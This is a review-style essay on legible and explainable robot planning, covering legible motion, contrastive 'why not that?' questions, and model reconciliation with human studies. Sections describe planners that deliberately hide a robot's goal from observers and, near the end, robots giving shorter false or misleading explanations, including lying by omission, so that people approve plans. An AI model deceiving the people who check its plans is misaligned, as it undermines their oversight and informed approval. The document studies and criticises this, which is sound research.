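Suppose the delivery robot's next job is to take a parcel to either the office or the laboratory. Either job requires a trolley and the key to the room. Fetching the office key first shows an onlooker after one step that the robot is going to the office, while fetching the trolley first leaves both goals possible. Fetching the key first makes the plan more legible without adding any effort, whereas a robot arm usually has to take a longer path to be more legible.

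Now suppose the observer knows that the goal is the office, and the robot still has to fetch the trolley, print a label and unlock the parcel store, in any order. Six orders are possible. After the first action two remain, and after the second only one. A robot that always did these jobs in the same order would be predictable from the start to people who had learned the order.

A robot can't always act in a way that leaves only one possible goal or one way to complete its plan. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore describe planners that aim to guarantee only that at most *j* goals remain possible, or that the remaining plans are at most a distance *d* apart. These planners also take into account what the observer can see. If the observer sees the robot take a key but can't tell which one, that step doesn't rule out any goals or plans.

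*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses probabilities instead of counts. It defines the legibility of a plan after *n* steps based on what the observer has seen and believed up to then. It also allows averages that give the early steps more weight, as the score for movements does. The paper notes that some tasks have no sufficiently legible plan. For example, if the office and the laboratory shared a key, the robot might be unable to show where it was going until it turned into one of the two corridors.

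### An early warning, if the checker uses it

Legibility mainly helps someone supervising a robot by warning them early that the robot has the wrong goal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested this with systems that help people with motor impairments to control a robot arm. The robot predicts which object the user wants and starts to help, but the user can't see the prediction. In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two objects that were close together. Halfway through, the simulation paused and participants had to say which object the robot had predicted. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54 per cent of trials, hardly better than guessing. With two levels of legible assistance, they were right in 96 and 99 per cent.

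In a second experiment, 15 people used a real arm. Legible assistance reduced the force of their joystick input by 27 per cent, presumably because they could see that the robot had identified their goal and they let it carry on, but the movements took 12 per cent longer. Some people in the simulation found the most legible setting too assertive and preferred the moderate one.

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, the case that matters most for catching errors. The person should notice the mistake sooner, but in their system the weight given to the user's input can fall from 60 to 20 per cent as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to the object. A user might therefore see the error clearly but have to push harder to correct it.

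In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that made errors. They asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and to push the arm to the right place whenever they thought it necessary. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts for half of the participants and 25 per cent for the other half. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately illegible, and in the illegible case the arm first moved towards holes it wasn't going to use.

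Legibility had no significant effect on how many errors people missed or how many needless corrections they made, and there was no clear evidence that it led them to step in earlier. With the more competent robot, people made their corrections when about 16 per cent of the path was left for legible motion and 14 per cent for predictable motion. With the less competent one, they waited until only 4 or 5 per cent was left for both kinds of motion. So even if participants recognised the wrong target early, they mostly did not correct the robot until its arm had nearly reached it.

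The robot's record made more difference. People missed 11 per cent of the less competent robot's errors but only 3 per cent of the more competent one's, and they also made more needless corrections to the competent robot. The researchers had expected the opposite because they assumed people would trust a good robot too much. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

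With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of legibility. Its errors were also a hard test, because in half of them the robot was going to put the shape down on the bench near the right hole. A curve that separates one hole from another doesn't help much in spotting a near miss. The result is still a reason for caution, because this study comes closest to what a checker does, and the large improvements in guessing goals did not lead to better error-catching.

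Even a perfectly legible robot reveals only its goal. If someone has entered the wrong destination for the package, a legible start lets the sender notice and stop the robot before it has gone far. But the sender can't tell from the robot's movement whether the door ahead is locked or the package contains glass. Legibility can also conflict with other things the sender cares about. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the planner moved the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer.

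### Hiding the goal

A planner can also use the formula to keep the probability of the true goal low for as long as possible. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the method to deception in this way, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans both legible and deliberately illegible motion for several observers. Hiding a goal can require little extra travel. In the example with A and B, a robot that spends its first 2 units heading midway between them keeps the probability of A at exactly 0.5 and travels only 0.13 units farther, compared with 0.2 for the bent path that revealed the goal. The direct path only raises the probability to 0.62 by the same point, so an onlooker would find it hard to tell a robot hiding its goal from one taking the shortest route.

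## What do people ask about a plan, and how can a planner answer "why not that instead?"

Even when a robot makes its destination obvious, people may still wonder why it chose that route. If the sender asks why the robot is going south, they want to know why it is going south rather than north. "To reach the office" is true but doesn't answer that question, because the north corridor leads to the office too.

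A question like "why this rather than that?" is a contrastive question, and the alternative the person has in mind is the foil. People often don't mention the foil. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. A foil also allows a shorter explanation, which only has to cover the difference between two cases rather than everything that led to a decision.

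### The questions people ask

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people online, none with a background in planning. The researchers described three tasks in detail and showed an animated plan for each. In the first, a family crossed a river in a boat that only some of them could sail. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants watched each video repeatedly until they had no new questions. They asked 168 questions in total, of which 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how".

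The researchers sorted the questions by the alternative each one implied:

| Question | Number | What the alternative plan has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | Leave A out |
| Why A at this point, and not B? | 35 | Do B at this point instead |
| Why isn't A in the plan? | 17 | Include A |
| Why does A come before (or after) B? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why does A happen outside this period? | 6 | Use A only within the period |
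| Why does A happen at this time? | 6 | Do A earlier or later by a given amount |
| Why doesn't A happen during this period? | 2 | Include A within the period |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | – |

By this count, 151 of the 168 questions (90 per cent) were contrastive. The other 17 were the "what" and "how" questions and six "why" questions about other things, such as why a square in the animation had changed colour.

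For the second and third videos, the researchers told participants to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan, which might have encouraged "why" questions. But participants could ask anything about the first video, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were "why" questions too.

The 90 per cent figure depends more on what counts as contrastive. When someone didn't mention an alternative, the researchers assumed the foil was the opposite of what happened. So "Why did the truck go there?" counts as "why did the truck go there rather than not go there?", and questions like this are in the largest group. Only the 35 questions in the second row named a particular action the person expected instead. This way of counting has some support, because many philosophers think every "why" question has a foil, stated or not. Fox and colleagues also suggested that when a plan is short, "why did you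 do that?" usually means "I would have done something else", but a planner needs to know what that something else is.

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review, states that several studies have shown people's questions about plans to be contrastive. But in a much larger study of questions to robots, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), only about 10 per cent were "why" questions, and only 28 per cent of those named an alternative. The study collected 1,893 questions from 100 people, who watched short videos of household robots and read reports of what a robot had done. People more often asked for details of what the robot had done (21.4 per cent), about its abilities (12.6 per cent) or about how well the task had gone (10.7 per cent). One researcher sorted all the questions, and a second person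 who sorted 96 of them agreed on 79 per cent.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. "Why" questions averaged 3.58, the second-lowest of 12 categories, though every category averaged more than 3.5. The highest average was 4.01, for questions about possible problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something.

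The two studies' results probably differ because their participants knew different things. Krarup and colleagues' participants knew the rules of the task and had seen every action, so the main thing left to ask was why. Wachowiak and colleagues' participants saw about half a minute of an unfamiliar robot, or read a short list of what it had done. Questions about details made up 36 per cent of the questions about the written reports but 16 per cent of the questions about the videos, where people could see the details for themselves. Wachowiak and colleagues also explicitly asked for questions that went beyond the video, which would have prompted more questions about abilities.

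Experience from an oil-drilling project fits this explanation. Krarup and colleagues report that while engineers were developing an automated planner for drilling, its users mostly asked about the planning model, to make sure it was correct. Once they knew and trusted the model, they asked more about particular actions and their alternatives. Contrastive questions seem to come mainly from people who know a task well enough to have an alternative in mind, such as the sender with the old map or anyone whose job is to approve familiar kinds of plans.

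### From a question to a second plan

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, proposed answering contrastive questions by making the planner produce the alternative. Krarup and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the 2019 paper, worked out the method for all seven types of question in the table.

Suppose the sender asks why the robot isn't taking the north corridor. The foil is any plan that includes the action "carry the package north". The software copies the planning model and adds a constraint that the plan must include this action. The planner that made the original plan then solves the new problem. A validator checks the result against the original model, and the sender sees both plans side by side with the difference in cost.

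Planning languages such as PDDL have no simple command for "use this action", so the software has to express the constraint with the ordinary parts of a planning model. It invents a new fact, which could have the name *north-used*:

| | Original model | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Robot and package at the depot | The same, so *north-used* is false |
| Preconditions of "carry north" | Robot at the depot and holding the package; corridor passable | The same |
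| Effects of "carry north" | Robot at the office | Robot at the office; *north-used* is true |
| Goal | Package delivered | Package delivered and *north-used* is true |

No other action makes *north-used* true, so every plan that reaches the new goal must include carrying the package north. The southern plan still delivers the package but no longer satisfies the goal. The best remaining plan takes 12 minutes instead of 9, so the answer to the sender is that going north would take 3 minutes longer.

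Krarup and colleagues write the restricted model as Π × φ, where Π is the original model and φ is the constraint. Every plan for Π × φ must be a plan for Π that also satisfies φ, so the restriction can't give the robot an ability it doesn't have. For the same reason, if the original plan was optimal, no alternative can be better.

The other types of question need similar tricks. To forbid an action, the software adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it in the goal. Since nothing can restore the fact, any plan with the action fails. To reverse the order of two actions, the software gives one of them a new precondition that only the other can make true. To replace an action at a particular point, it keeps the plan up to that point, works out the state after the action the person suggested, and has the planner continue from there. The earlier steps stay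 the same, even if they no longer suit what comes after.

If the sender asks about the middle corridor, the software requires *middle-used* in the same way. No action in the model unlocks the door there, so no plan can meet the new goal, and the software reports this to the sender.

A planner can establish this easily with four routes, but in a larger problem it might run out of time. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 standard planning problems. The planner had three minutes for each question, or six for the slowest problem. It found no plan for 86 of them, and it didn't prove that any of those 86 were impossible. Questions that forbade an action were the hardest, with 30 out of 120 unanswered, and some of the forbidden actions may have been essential. An interface should therefore distinguish "there is no such plan" from "the planner didn't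 find one", because someone checking a plan could easily mistake the second for the first.

When the planner did succeed, it was usually about as fast as it had been with the original problem, and the median delay was less than 4 seconds for every problem. Sometimes the alternative was better than the original plan. One random replacement shortened a plan of 256 time units by about 85. This can happen because planners often stop at a good plan without finding the best one. In those cases, the answer to "why not that instead?" is that the person's idea is better.

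### A tree of alternatives

One answer often leads to another question. Each restricted model can be the starting point for a further restriction, so the questions form a tree with the original model at its root. The person can add a constraint to any model in the tree or go back to an earlier one. If the delivery robot is due to leave at 11:00, part of the tree could look like this:

| Constraints | Best plan |
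|---|---|
| None | South, 9 minutes |
| Use the north corridor | North, 12 minutes |
| Use the middle corridor | None |
| Avoid the south corridor | North, 12 minutes |
| Avoid the south and north corridors | Wait until noon and take the lift, 67 minutes |
| Avoid both and hand over the package by 11:30 | None |

The plan with the lift is bad, but it gives the sender new information, because they thought the lift was broken and would never have asked about it. If the sender knows that someone has cancelled the lift reservation, the hour of waiting also shows them that the robot's records are out of date.

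Krarup and colleagues point out that a series of questions can also approximate a question the model can't express. For example, someone might ask why a pallet took so long to get from one shelf to another. None of the seven constraints limits the time between two actions, but the person can restrict each action to a set period and move the two periods closer together with each new question.

Adding more constraints could make the problems too hard to solve, so in a second test the researchers added up to 12 random constraints, one after another, to each of 30 planning problems. With all 12, the planner could still solve 20 of the problems within five minutes. With five, about the number of questions people asked in the user study described below, it could solve all but three. The researchers threw out any question that made a problem provably unsolvable, so the test doesn't show how often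 people would ask for something impossible.

The conversation ends when the person stops asking. They may have accepted the original plan or one of the alternatives, or rejected them all. The software can't determine which, because it has no record of what the person believes. A system that needs approval before it acts would have to request it separately.

### Questions about continuous change

Sarwar extended the method to systems that mix discrete steps with continuous change. In these systems, a person can ask why an action was chosen and why it happens when it does, and there are infinitely many possible times. His eight types of question include why the plan isn't shorter and why an action doesn't happen less often.

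One of his examples is a car that has to travel at least 30 units of distance and stop within 50 units of time. It can change its acceleration in steps of 1, between −1 and 1. The planner's solution is to accelerate for 1 unit of time, coast for 30 and brake for 1, which takes 32 units in total. This plan is valid but very slow. If the car accelerated for half the distance and braked for the other half, it would need only 2√30, or about 11, units of time.

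Asking why the car can't get there faster adds a limit on the total time. With a limit of 16, the planner has to find a faster plan, but no plan meets a limit of 8. Sarwar's software searches for a good alternative by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which the best value could lie, so the answer depends less on the first alternative the planner happens to find. The comparison of the two plans includes the time spent in each continuous process, because two plans can contain the same actions and differ only in their timing.

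A failed search doesn't prove that no plan exists, so Sarwar adds a separate check with verification software, which looks for any way to reach the goal within a fixed bound. If it finds none, the person knows there is no plan within that bound, though there might still be a longer one.

### When the planner misses the point

A sender who asks "Why are you going south?" hasn't said what the alternative is. If the software responds by forbidding the south corridor, the planner will return the northern plan. That answers a sender who had the north corridor in mind, but not one who was thinking of the middle corridor or of waiting until the afternoon. Cashmore and colleagues mention an earlier example in which the same question needed a different explanation in each of two contexts, and misinterpreting it led to an unsatisfying answer in both.

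Both teams avoided the problem by having people choose a type of question from a menu and fill in the action. The software then doesn't have to guess, but people have to express their question in the planner's terms, which is hard if they don't know the names of the actions.

Language models could do the translation. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use language-model agents to connect people with a planner that explains why goals conflict. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) includes tasks with restrictions in plain English, such as "Do not perform action3 with object1 and object2", along with the matching line for the planning file. Unlike that restriction, a question such as "Why is it going that way?" doesn't name the action or the objects. Even a perfect translator can't identify an alternative that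 the person never mentioned, but it could ask for one or show the results for several likely foils.

The planner can also satisfy the right constraint in a pointless way. Fox and colleagues noticed early on that if a person inserts an action into a plan, the planner may undo it and carry on as before. They considered forbidding the planner to return to the earlier state, but it could still rejoin the original plan a few steps later.

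Cashmore and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, which have to put two pallets on the right shelves. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both pallets in 20.0 minutes, although Tom passes one of them on the way. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. In the planner's alternative, Tom picks the pallet up and puts it straight back down, and Jerry delivers it as before. This takes 23.5 minutes, so the user's idea seems to add 3.5 minutes, but this plan doesn't really test the idea. When the user asks again and requires Tom to unload the pallet at its destination, the plan takes 21.5 minutes, which is still longer than the original, but only by 1.5 minutes.

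Krarup and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring the person's action to contribute to the goal. Their software marks every fact that the action makes true, then every fact that depends on a marked one, and requires the chain to reach the goal. They tested it by asking why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, which neither delivery needs. With the simple constraint, Tom prepares the shelf and nobody uses it. With the stronger one, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and takes it to the right shelf. Tom has to prepare shelf 4 before putting the pallet there, but could deliver the pallet without doing either.

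Ruling out every such detour would probably take a long search, and a sensible plan may not exist. Krarup and colleagues also doubt that people always want their action to be useful. Someone might ask about an extra task just to see whether the schedule has room for it.

The main remedy in both papers is to ask again, as the user did about Tom and the pallet. This works if the person reads the alternative plan closely enough to see that it's silly. Someone who compares only the plans' costs could reject a good idea that the alternative plan didn't actually test.

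### Knowing that the alternative is worse, but not why

Later in the original warehouse plan, Tom drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 for no obvious reason. If the user asks the planner to leave this trip out, the new plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20.0. The trip therefore saves time, but the 3.5-minute difference doesn't explain why. Tom makes the trip to get out of Jerry's way, since only one robot fits at a shelf. A user can work this out by comparing the two plans, but the software doesn't point it out.

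Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to use their software on this warehouse plan until they were satisfied that they understood it. Ten saw the differences between the plans in colour, along with the costs. The other ten saw the two plans side by side with no highlighting. The first group asked an average of 5.1 questions and spent 24.2 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the second. On a questionnaire about how satisfying the explanations were, the median answer was "somewhat agree" in the first group and "neutral" in the second.

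This is evidence that highlighting the differences makes people more satisfied. It doesn't show that contrastive questions help, because both groups could ask them. The researchers also didn't test whether anyone understood the plan better. The reported p-value, about one in ten million, looks too small, since the same t-value from 20 people would give about 3 in 100,000. The researchers presumably treated every answer on the questionnaire as independent, although each person gave several.

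In the first group's comments, one person had "no problem understanding the plan thanks to the system", but others wanted to know the rules behind the plan or the logic behind a particular action. One asked for the explanation as a sentence. For robots whose software represents beliefs and goals, Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found some evidence that people prefer contrastive answers and trust the system more after getting them.

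Both teams suggest ways to include the reasons. Cashmore and colleagues sketch a diagram that shows how the steps in each plan support one another and marks the differences in colour, though they expect large plans to need simplifying first. For impossible requests, Krarup and colleagues suggest, as future work, relaxing the person's constraints until a plan exists again and then working out what the constraints had prevented. The answer could then be that an action takes so long that it leaves no time for a later step.

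In the delivery example, leaving out the reasons could mislead the sender. The sender's map shows a 4-minute route to the north, but the robot says going north takes 12 minutes. Without hearing about the rubble, the sender might reasonably decide that the robot's map is wrong. The problem is worse for the middle corridor, where the sender's map shows a 6-minute route and the robot says only that there is no plan. Asking for more alternatives won't show whose map is right, because the planner computes them all from the model the sender has begun to doubt.

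## How can an explanation correct a person's wrong picture of the task?

The sender in the delivery example needs to hear about the rubble in the north corridor. That one fact explains why the robot isn't going north, and the sender can also use it to correct the map. Model reconciliation finds such facts automatically. The robot keeps its plan and tells the person the facts they need to see why it makes sense. This changes the person's mental model, whereas Krarup and colleagues answer questions by adding constraints to the planner's model.

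Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from two planning models, the robot's model *R* and the person's mental model *H*. The robot has a plan π that is optimal in *R* but not in *H*:

*C*(π, *R*) = *C*\*(*R*), but *C*(π, *H*) > *C*\*(*H*)

Here *C*(π, *R*) is the cost of the plan in the robot's model and *C*\*(*R*) is the cost of the best plan in that model. If a plan can't be carried out in a model, its cost there is infinite. A complete explanation is a set of corrections *E* that makes the plan optimal for the person too:

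*C*(π, *H* + *E*) = *C*\*(*H* + *E*)

An explanation can correct the person's beliefs about the starting state, the goal, or the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. Each correction brings the person's model of the task closer to the robot's, so the robot never tells the person anything inconsistent with its own model.

### How much to tell

In the delivery example, the sender does not know four facts: there is rubble in the north corridor, the middle door is locked, the lift works again, and someone has reserved the lift until noon. Chakraborti and colleagues define several kinds of explanation, which differ in how many of these facts the robot tells the sender.

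| Explanation | Definition | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | All differences that concern the actions in the plan | Nothing |
| Minimally complete | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal in the updated mental model | Rubble in the north, middle door locked |
| Minimally monotonic | The fewest facts that do this and that no later disclosure can undo | Rubble in the north, middle door locked, lift reserved |
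| Full model patch | All differences | All four facts |

The full patch is easy to compute and always complete, because it makes the two models the same. But it can be long and mostly irrelevant to the plan. The plan patch leaves out too much here. Both models agree about the south corridor, so the sender would receive no correction and still expect the robot to go north.

The minimally complete explanation needs two facts, the rubble and the locked door. If the sender heard only about the rubble, they would expect the robot to take the 6-minute route through the middle corridor. If they heard only about the locked door, they would still expect it to take the 4-minute route north. Once they know both facts, the best route on their map is south. The lift doesn't matter, because the sender thinks it is broken.

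This explanation can fail later. If a colleague mentions that the lift is working again, the sender will see a 7-minute route and the southern plan will look wrong again. The monotonic explanation prevents this by adding that the lift is reserved. It doesn't have to include the repair, because the repair makes no difference to someone who knows about the reservation. (A sender who hears that someone has reserved a broken lift will probably guess the rest.)

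In this example, the longer explanation is the shorter one plus a fact, but that isn't always so. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a Fetch robot, a wheeled robot with one arm, that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A person who doesn't know this sees no reason for the tucking step. Telling them that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will think the plan is missing a step. The monotonic explanation omits the fact about the tucked arm and instead tells them that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

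### Searching through models

The robot can either tell or withhold each fact, so *n* differences between the models give 2ⁿ possible updated models. Four differences give 16. The search moves between these models by changing one fact at a time, and it must check whether the plan is optimal in each model it reaches.

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the person's model and adds as few facts as possible, giving priority to facts about the robot's plan or the plan the person would currently expect. In the delivery example, the sender expects the robot to go north, so the search first tries adding the rubble. The best plan in the updated model is the middle corridor, so the search next tries adding the locked door. The best plan is then the southern route, which is the robot's plan, so the search can stop.

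The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely withhold. The robot can safely withhold the fact that the lift was repaired, but withholding any of the other three facts makes some other route look better. The search can therefore rule out every larger set that contains one of those three, so it tests only five of the 16 models. In Chakraborti and colleagues' experiments with block-stacking problems, the same shortcut reduced the number of models to test from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

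The researchers created the person's models for these experiments by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model. With ten deletions, the minimally complete explanations contained only one to three facts. In a package-delivery domain with five deletions, they contained four or five, so they left out at most one.

The searches could be slow because each test requires solving a planning problem. On one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. In a rover domain, monotonic explanations took 34 to 63 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for minimally complete ones. These times are from 2017, but the number of models still doubles with each additional difference.

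A faster version replaces the test for optimality with three simpler checks: the plan must be valid in the updated model, each of its actions must contribute something, and either the plan must score better than it did before the update or the plan the person originally expected must have become impossible. This version can stop before the explanation is complete. If the rubble blocked the north corridor completely, it would stop after giving that single fact, and the sender would then ask about the middle corridor. In two of the package-delivery problems, it produced three facts when a complete explanation needed five.

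### Explaining or doing what the person expects

The robot could avoid explaining anything by going north, which takes 12 minutes. If telling each fact takes *a* minutes, going south with a minimally complete explanation takes 9 + 2*a* minutes, so explaining is better as long as *a* is below 1.5. A monotonic explanation has three facts, so it is worthwhile only if *a* is below 1, and the full patch is worthwhile only if *a* is below 0.75.

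This treats each delivery separately. If the sender orders ten deliveries and remembers what the robot told them, two facts save 30 minutes in total, so explaining is worthwhile unless each fact takes more than 15 minutes to convey.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built this choice into the planner. They weighted the plan's extra cost instead of the facts, which has the same effect. Their planner can also choose a plan that isn't the robot's best but needs less explanation. In their demonstration, a robot in a damaged building can't take the route its commander expects. It could take its best route and explain three changes to the map, or clear rubble from another passage and explain only one. They also suggest that a robot with new abilities after a software update could introduce a few of them at a time and otherwise behave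 as before.

In their study with people, the robot's best plans cost an average of 5.5 units and required explaining 2.5 facts. The compromise plans cost 8.5 and required explaining one fact, and the plans people expected cost 16 and required no explanation. With these averages, a full explanation is best if each fact adds less than 2 units, the compromise is best between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan is best above 7.5. These limits are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

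The formula counts the burden on the robot but leaves out the effort a person needs to understand the facts and work out what follows from them. In the same study, compromise plans spared the robot some explaining, but people asked for explanations of them about as often as they did for the robot's best plans, because both looked wrong on their maps.

Sreedharan and colleagues treat telling a person a fact as one more action in the plan, with its own cost. They point out that the robot's ordinary actions can also change what an observer believes. For example, a person who sees the robot go through a door they thought was locked learns that it was open. This doesn't help someone who has to approve the plan before it starts.

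### How people explain and judge plans

The experiments with deleted facts involved no people. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper, tested the approach in a simulated search of a damaged building. One part of the study examined how people explain plans, and the other how they judge a robot's plans.

In the first part, students played the robot. They saw the true map, a plan and a teammate's outdated map, and they had to mark changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Each student explained 12 plans. One group of 12 students had no other instructions, while a second group of 10 was also told to use as little information as they needed. The researchers excluded data from five other students who misunderstood the task.

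The first group mostly marked every difference, as in a full patch, while the second mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can find the shortest complete explanation on small maps, but they don't seem to prefer it unless someone asks them to be brief. The researchers suggest this is because the full patches were fairly short and nobody was in a hurry.

The study can't show that people would naturally choose to correct a teammate's map, because the instructions told them to. Most participants agreed that the map changes were necessary, but they were less confident that the changes were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan with particular alternatives or calculated the cost of each. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti and colleagues later overstated the result by writing that participants considered this kind of explanation both necessary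 and sufficient.

In the second part, 27 other participants played the commander. They saw 12 maps that might differ from the robot's, each with a plan, and had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or skip to the next map. On half of the maps, they saw the robot's best plan, with a randomly chosen type of explanation if they asked for one. On the other half, they could see the robot's best plan, a compromise plan, or the plan that was best on their own map.

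| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Judging the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judging it incorrectly | −20 |
| Asking for an explanation | −5 |
| Skipping the map | 0 |
| Accepting a plan that can't be carried out | −400 |

Everyone received 10 dollars, and a high score could earn them up to 10 more.

Participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the right choice. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. People asked for explanations less often when the plan was the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute these requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. The number of cases is unclear because the paper lists 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each would give only 324.

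The researchers warned participants about plans that couldn't be carried out, to discourage guessing, but never showed them any, so the last row of the scoring table never applied. The study therefore didn't test whether explanations help people catch such a plan, or whether a convincing explanation would lead them to accept one. It is also hard to tell how carefully participants checked, because the right answer after a minimally complete explanation or a full patch was always "optimal". Someone who simply believed the robot would have been right every time in those cases.

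The explanations were also always true, and the accuracy results cover only people who had asked for one, with no comparison group that received none. The study still shows that people can use a few map corrections to recognise that a good plan is good. The growth in trust was reasonable because the robot never proposed anything unworkable, but it tells us little about how people would treat a robot that sometimes did.

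### Estimating what the person believes

The original method assumes that the robot knows the person's mental model exactly. In the delivery example, though, the robot might know which map the sender has but not what they have heard since. Sreedharan and colleagues describe several ways to handle this uncertainty.

If the robot is unsure whether the sender holds particular beliefs, it can give each one a probability. Suppose it is certain that the sender hasn't heard about the rubble, but estimates a 70 per cent chance that they know about the locked door. An explanation that mentions only the rubble then has a 70 per cent chance of being complete. The robot can be certain that its explanation is complete only if it mentions both, but the sender probably already knows about the door.

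The robot could also ask about the door first. It would then have to tell the person 1.3 facts on average instead of two, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less effort than telling 0.7 of a fact. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such questions can amount to lying by omission, because the robot stops explaining if the answer shows that the plan already looks optimal to the person, even if the person is wrong about other things.

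If the robot is unsure about ten of a person's beliefs, the person might have any of 1,024 mental models. The robot can construct two models instead of testing them all, one in which every uncertain fact makes planning as easy as possible and one in which every uncertain fact makes it as hard as possible. If the plan is optimal in the easy model and can be carried out in the hard one, it is optimal in all 1,024. The same method works for several listeners with different beliefs, since the robot can treat their models as the possible models of a single person.

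A robot that knows even less about a person's beliefs can learn from feedback. People see a plan with various messages about the task and mark which steps make sense to them. A program learns to predict these marks, and the robot then looks for the smallest set of messages that should make every step make sense. This requires data from people whose beliefs are similar to the eventual listener's.

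A simpler option is to let the person name a foil. If the sender asks, "Why not north?", the robot only has to mention the rubble, which makes north slower than south. It doesn't need to know whether the sender has heard about the locked door. If they haven't, they can ask about the middle corridor next. This requires less guessing about the person, but it covers only the alternatives they think of.

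The original method also assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as well as a planner can, which is unrealistic for long plans. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem or showing a worse alternative. They acknowledge that nobody can yet model people's reasoning accurately enough to predict how hard they will find an explanation.

### When the robot has no words for the facts

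A robot can say that the door is locked only if its model represents locked doors. Many systems learn their models from data and represent the world in ways most users can't understand. A robot that learned to navigate from camera images might avoid the middle corridor without representing the lock separately.

Sreedharan and colleagues propose explaining a robot's plan in the person's vocabulary, translating only the parts of the robot's model that the explanation needs. The person supplies concepts, such as "door locked", and a program learns to recognise each one in the robot's data. The system then runs trials in a simulator to find which concepts an action depends on.

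The translation adds sources of error. The program may fail to recognise a locked door, and the trials may miss a condition that matters, so the method also estimates how likely each translated fact is to be true. It can detect when the person's concepts are insufficient, and then it has to collect more. It also assumes that the person and the robot already agree on what counts as an action. This assumption fails if the robot plans individual wheel movements and the person thinks in trips down a corridor.

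### Misleading explanations

If designers let the robot say things it knows are false, the same search can find shorter explanations. The robot could tell the sender that a closed fire door blocks the way to both the north and middle corridors. That is one statement instead of two, and south would be the best route on the updated map. It would count as a complete explanation, because completeness requires only that the plan look optimal to the person.

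Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online what they thought of such behaviour. Participants imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. In one scenario, one teammate asks why the other took a roundabout route. The true explanation involves rubble in several places, but falsely saying that one door is blocked would satisfy the teammate who asked, with less communication. In one version both teammates were human, in another a robot misled a human, and in the third a human misled a robot.

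Participants tended to accept the white lie, especially when the listener was a robot, in which case about 60 per cent were positive about it. When they learned that the teammate would probably find out, they no longer tended to approve unless the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, which included other kinds of manipulation, most people were clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. They judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.

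They were more positive about an explanation that was true but wasn't the real reason for the plan. In this scenario, the teammate says that two parts of the building aren't connected, but hadn't considered this when planning. With two human teammates, only 15 per cent objected. Such an explanation could help someone check a plan, because it gives them a correct fact, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the robot made its decision.

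These were opinions about an imagined situation, and the questions stated that the lie would make the explanation more effective. They don't show how people would react if a robot had actually misled them. A later version, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), emphasises that a system can behave this way without malicious intent. It could happen in a cooperative team if the designers rewarded only the team's performance.

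The 2018 paper compares such lies with doctors who withhold information from patients. Support for this practice has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. Patients also start out knowing roughly what each side's role is, which people who work with robots generally don't. The paper also asks what a patient is consenting to if the doctor hasn't told them the whole truth. The same question arises when a person approves a plan. If the sender agrees to the southern route because of an invented fire door, they haven't really checked the plan.

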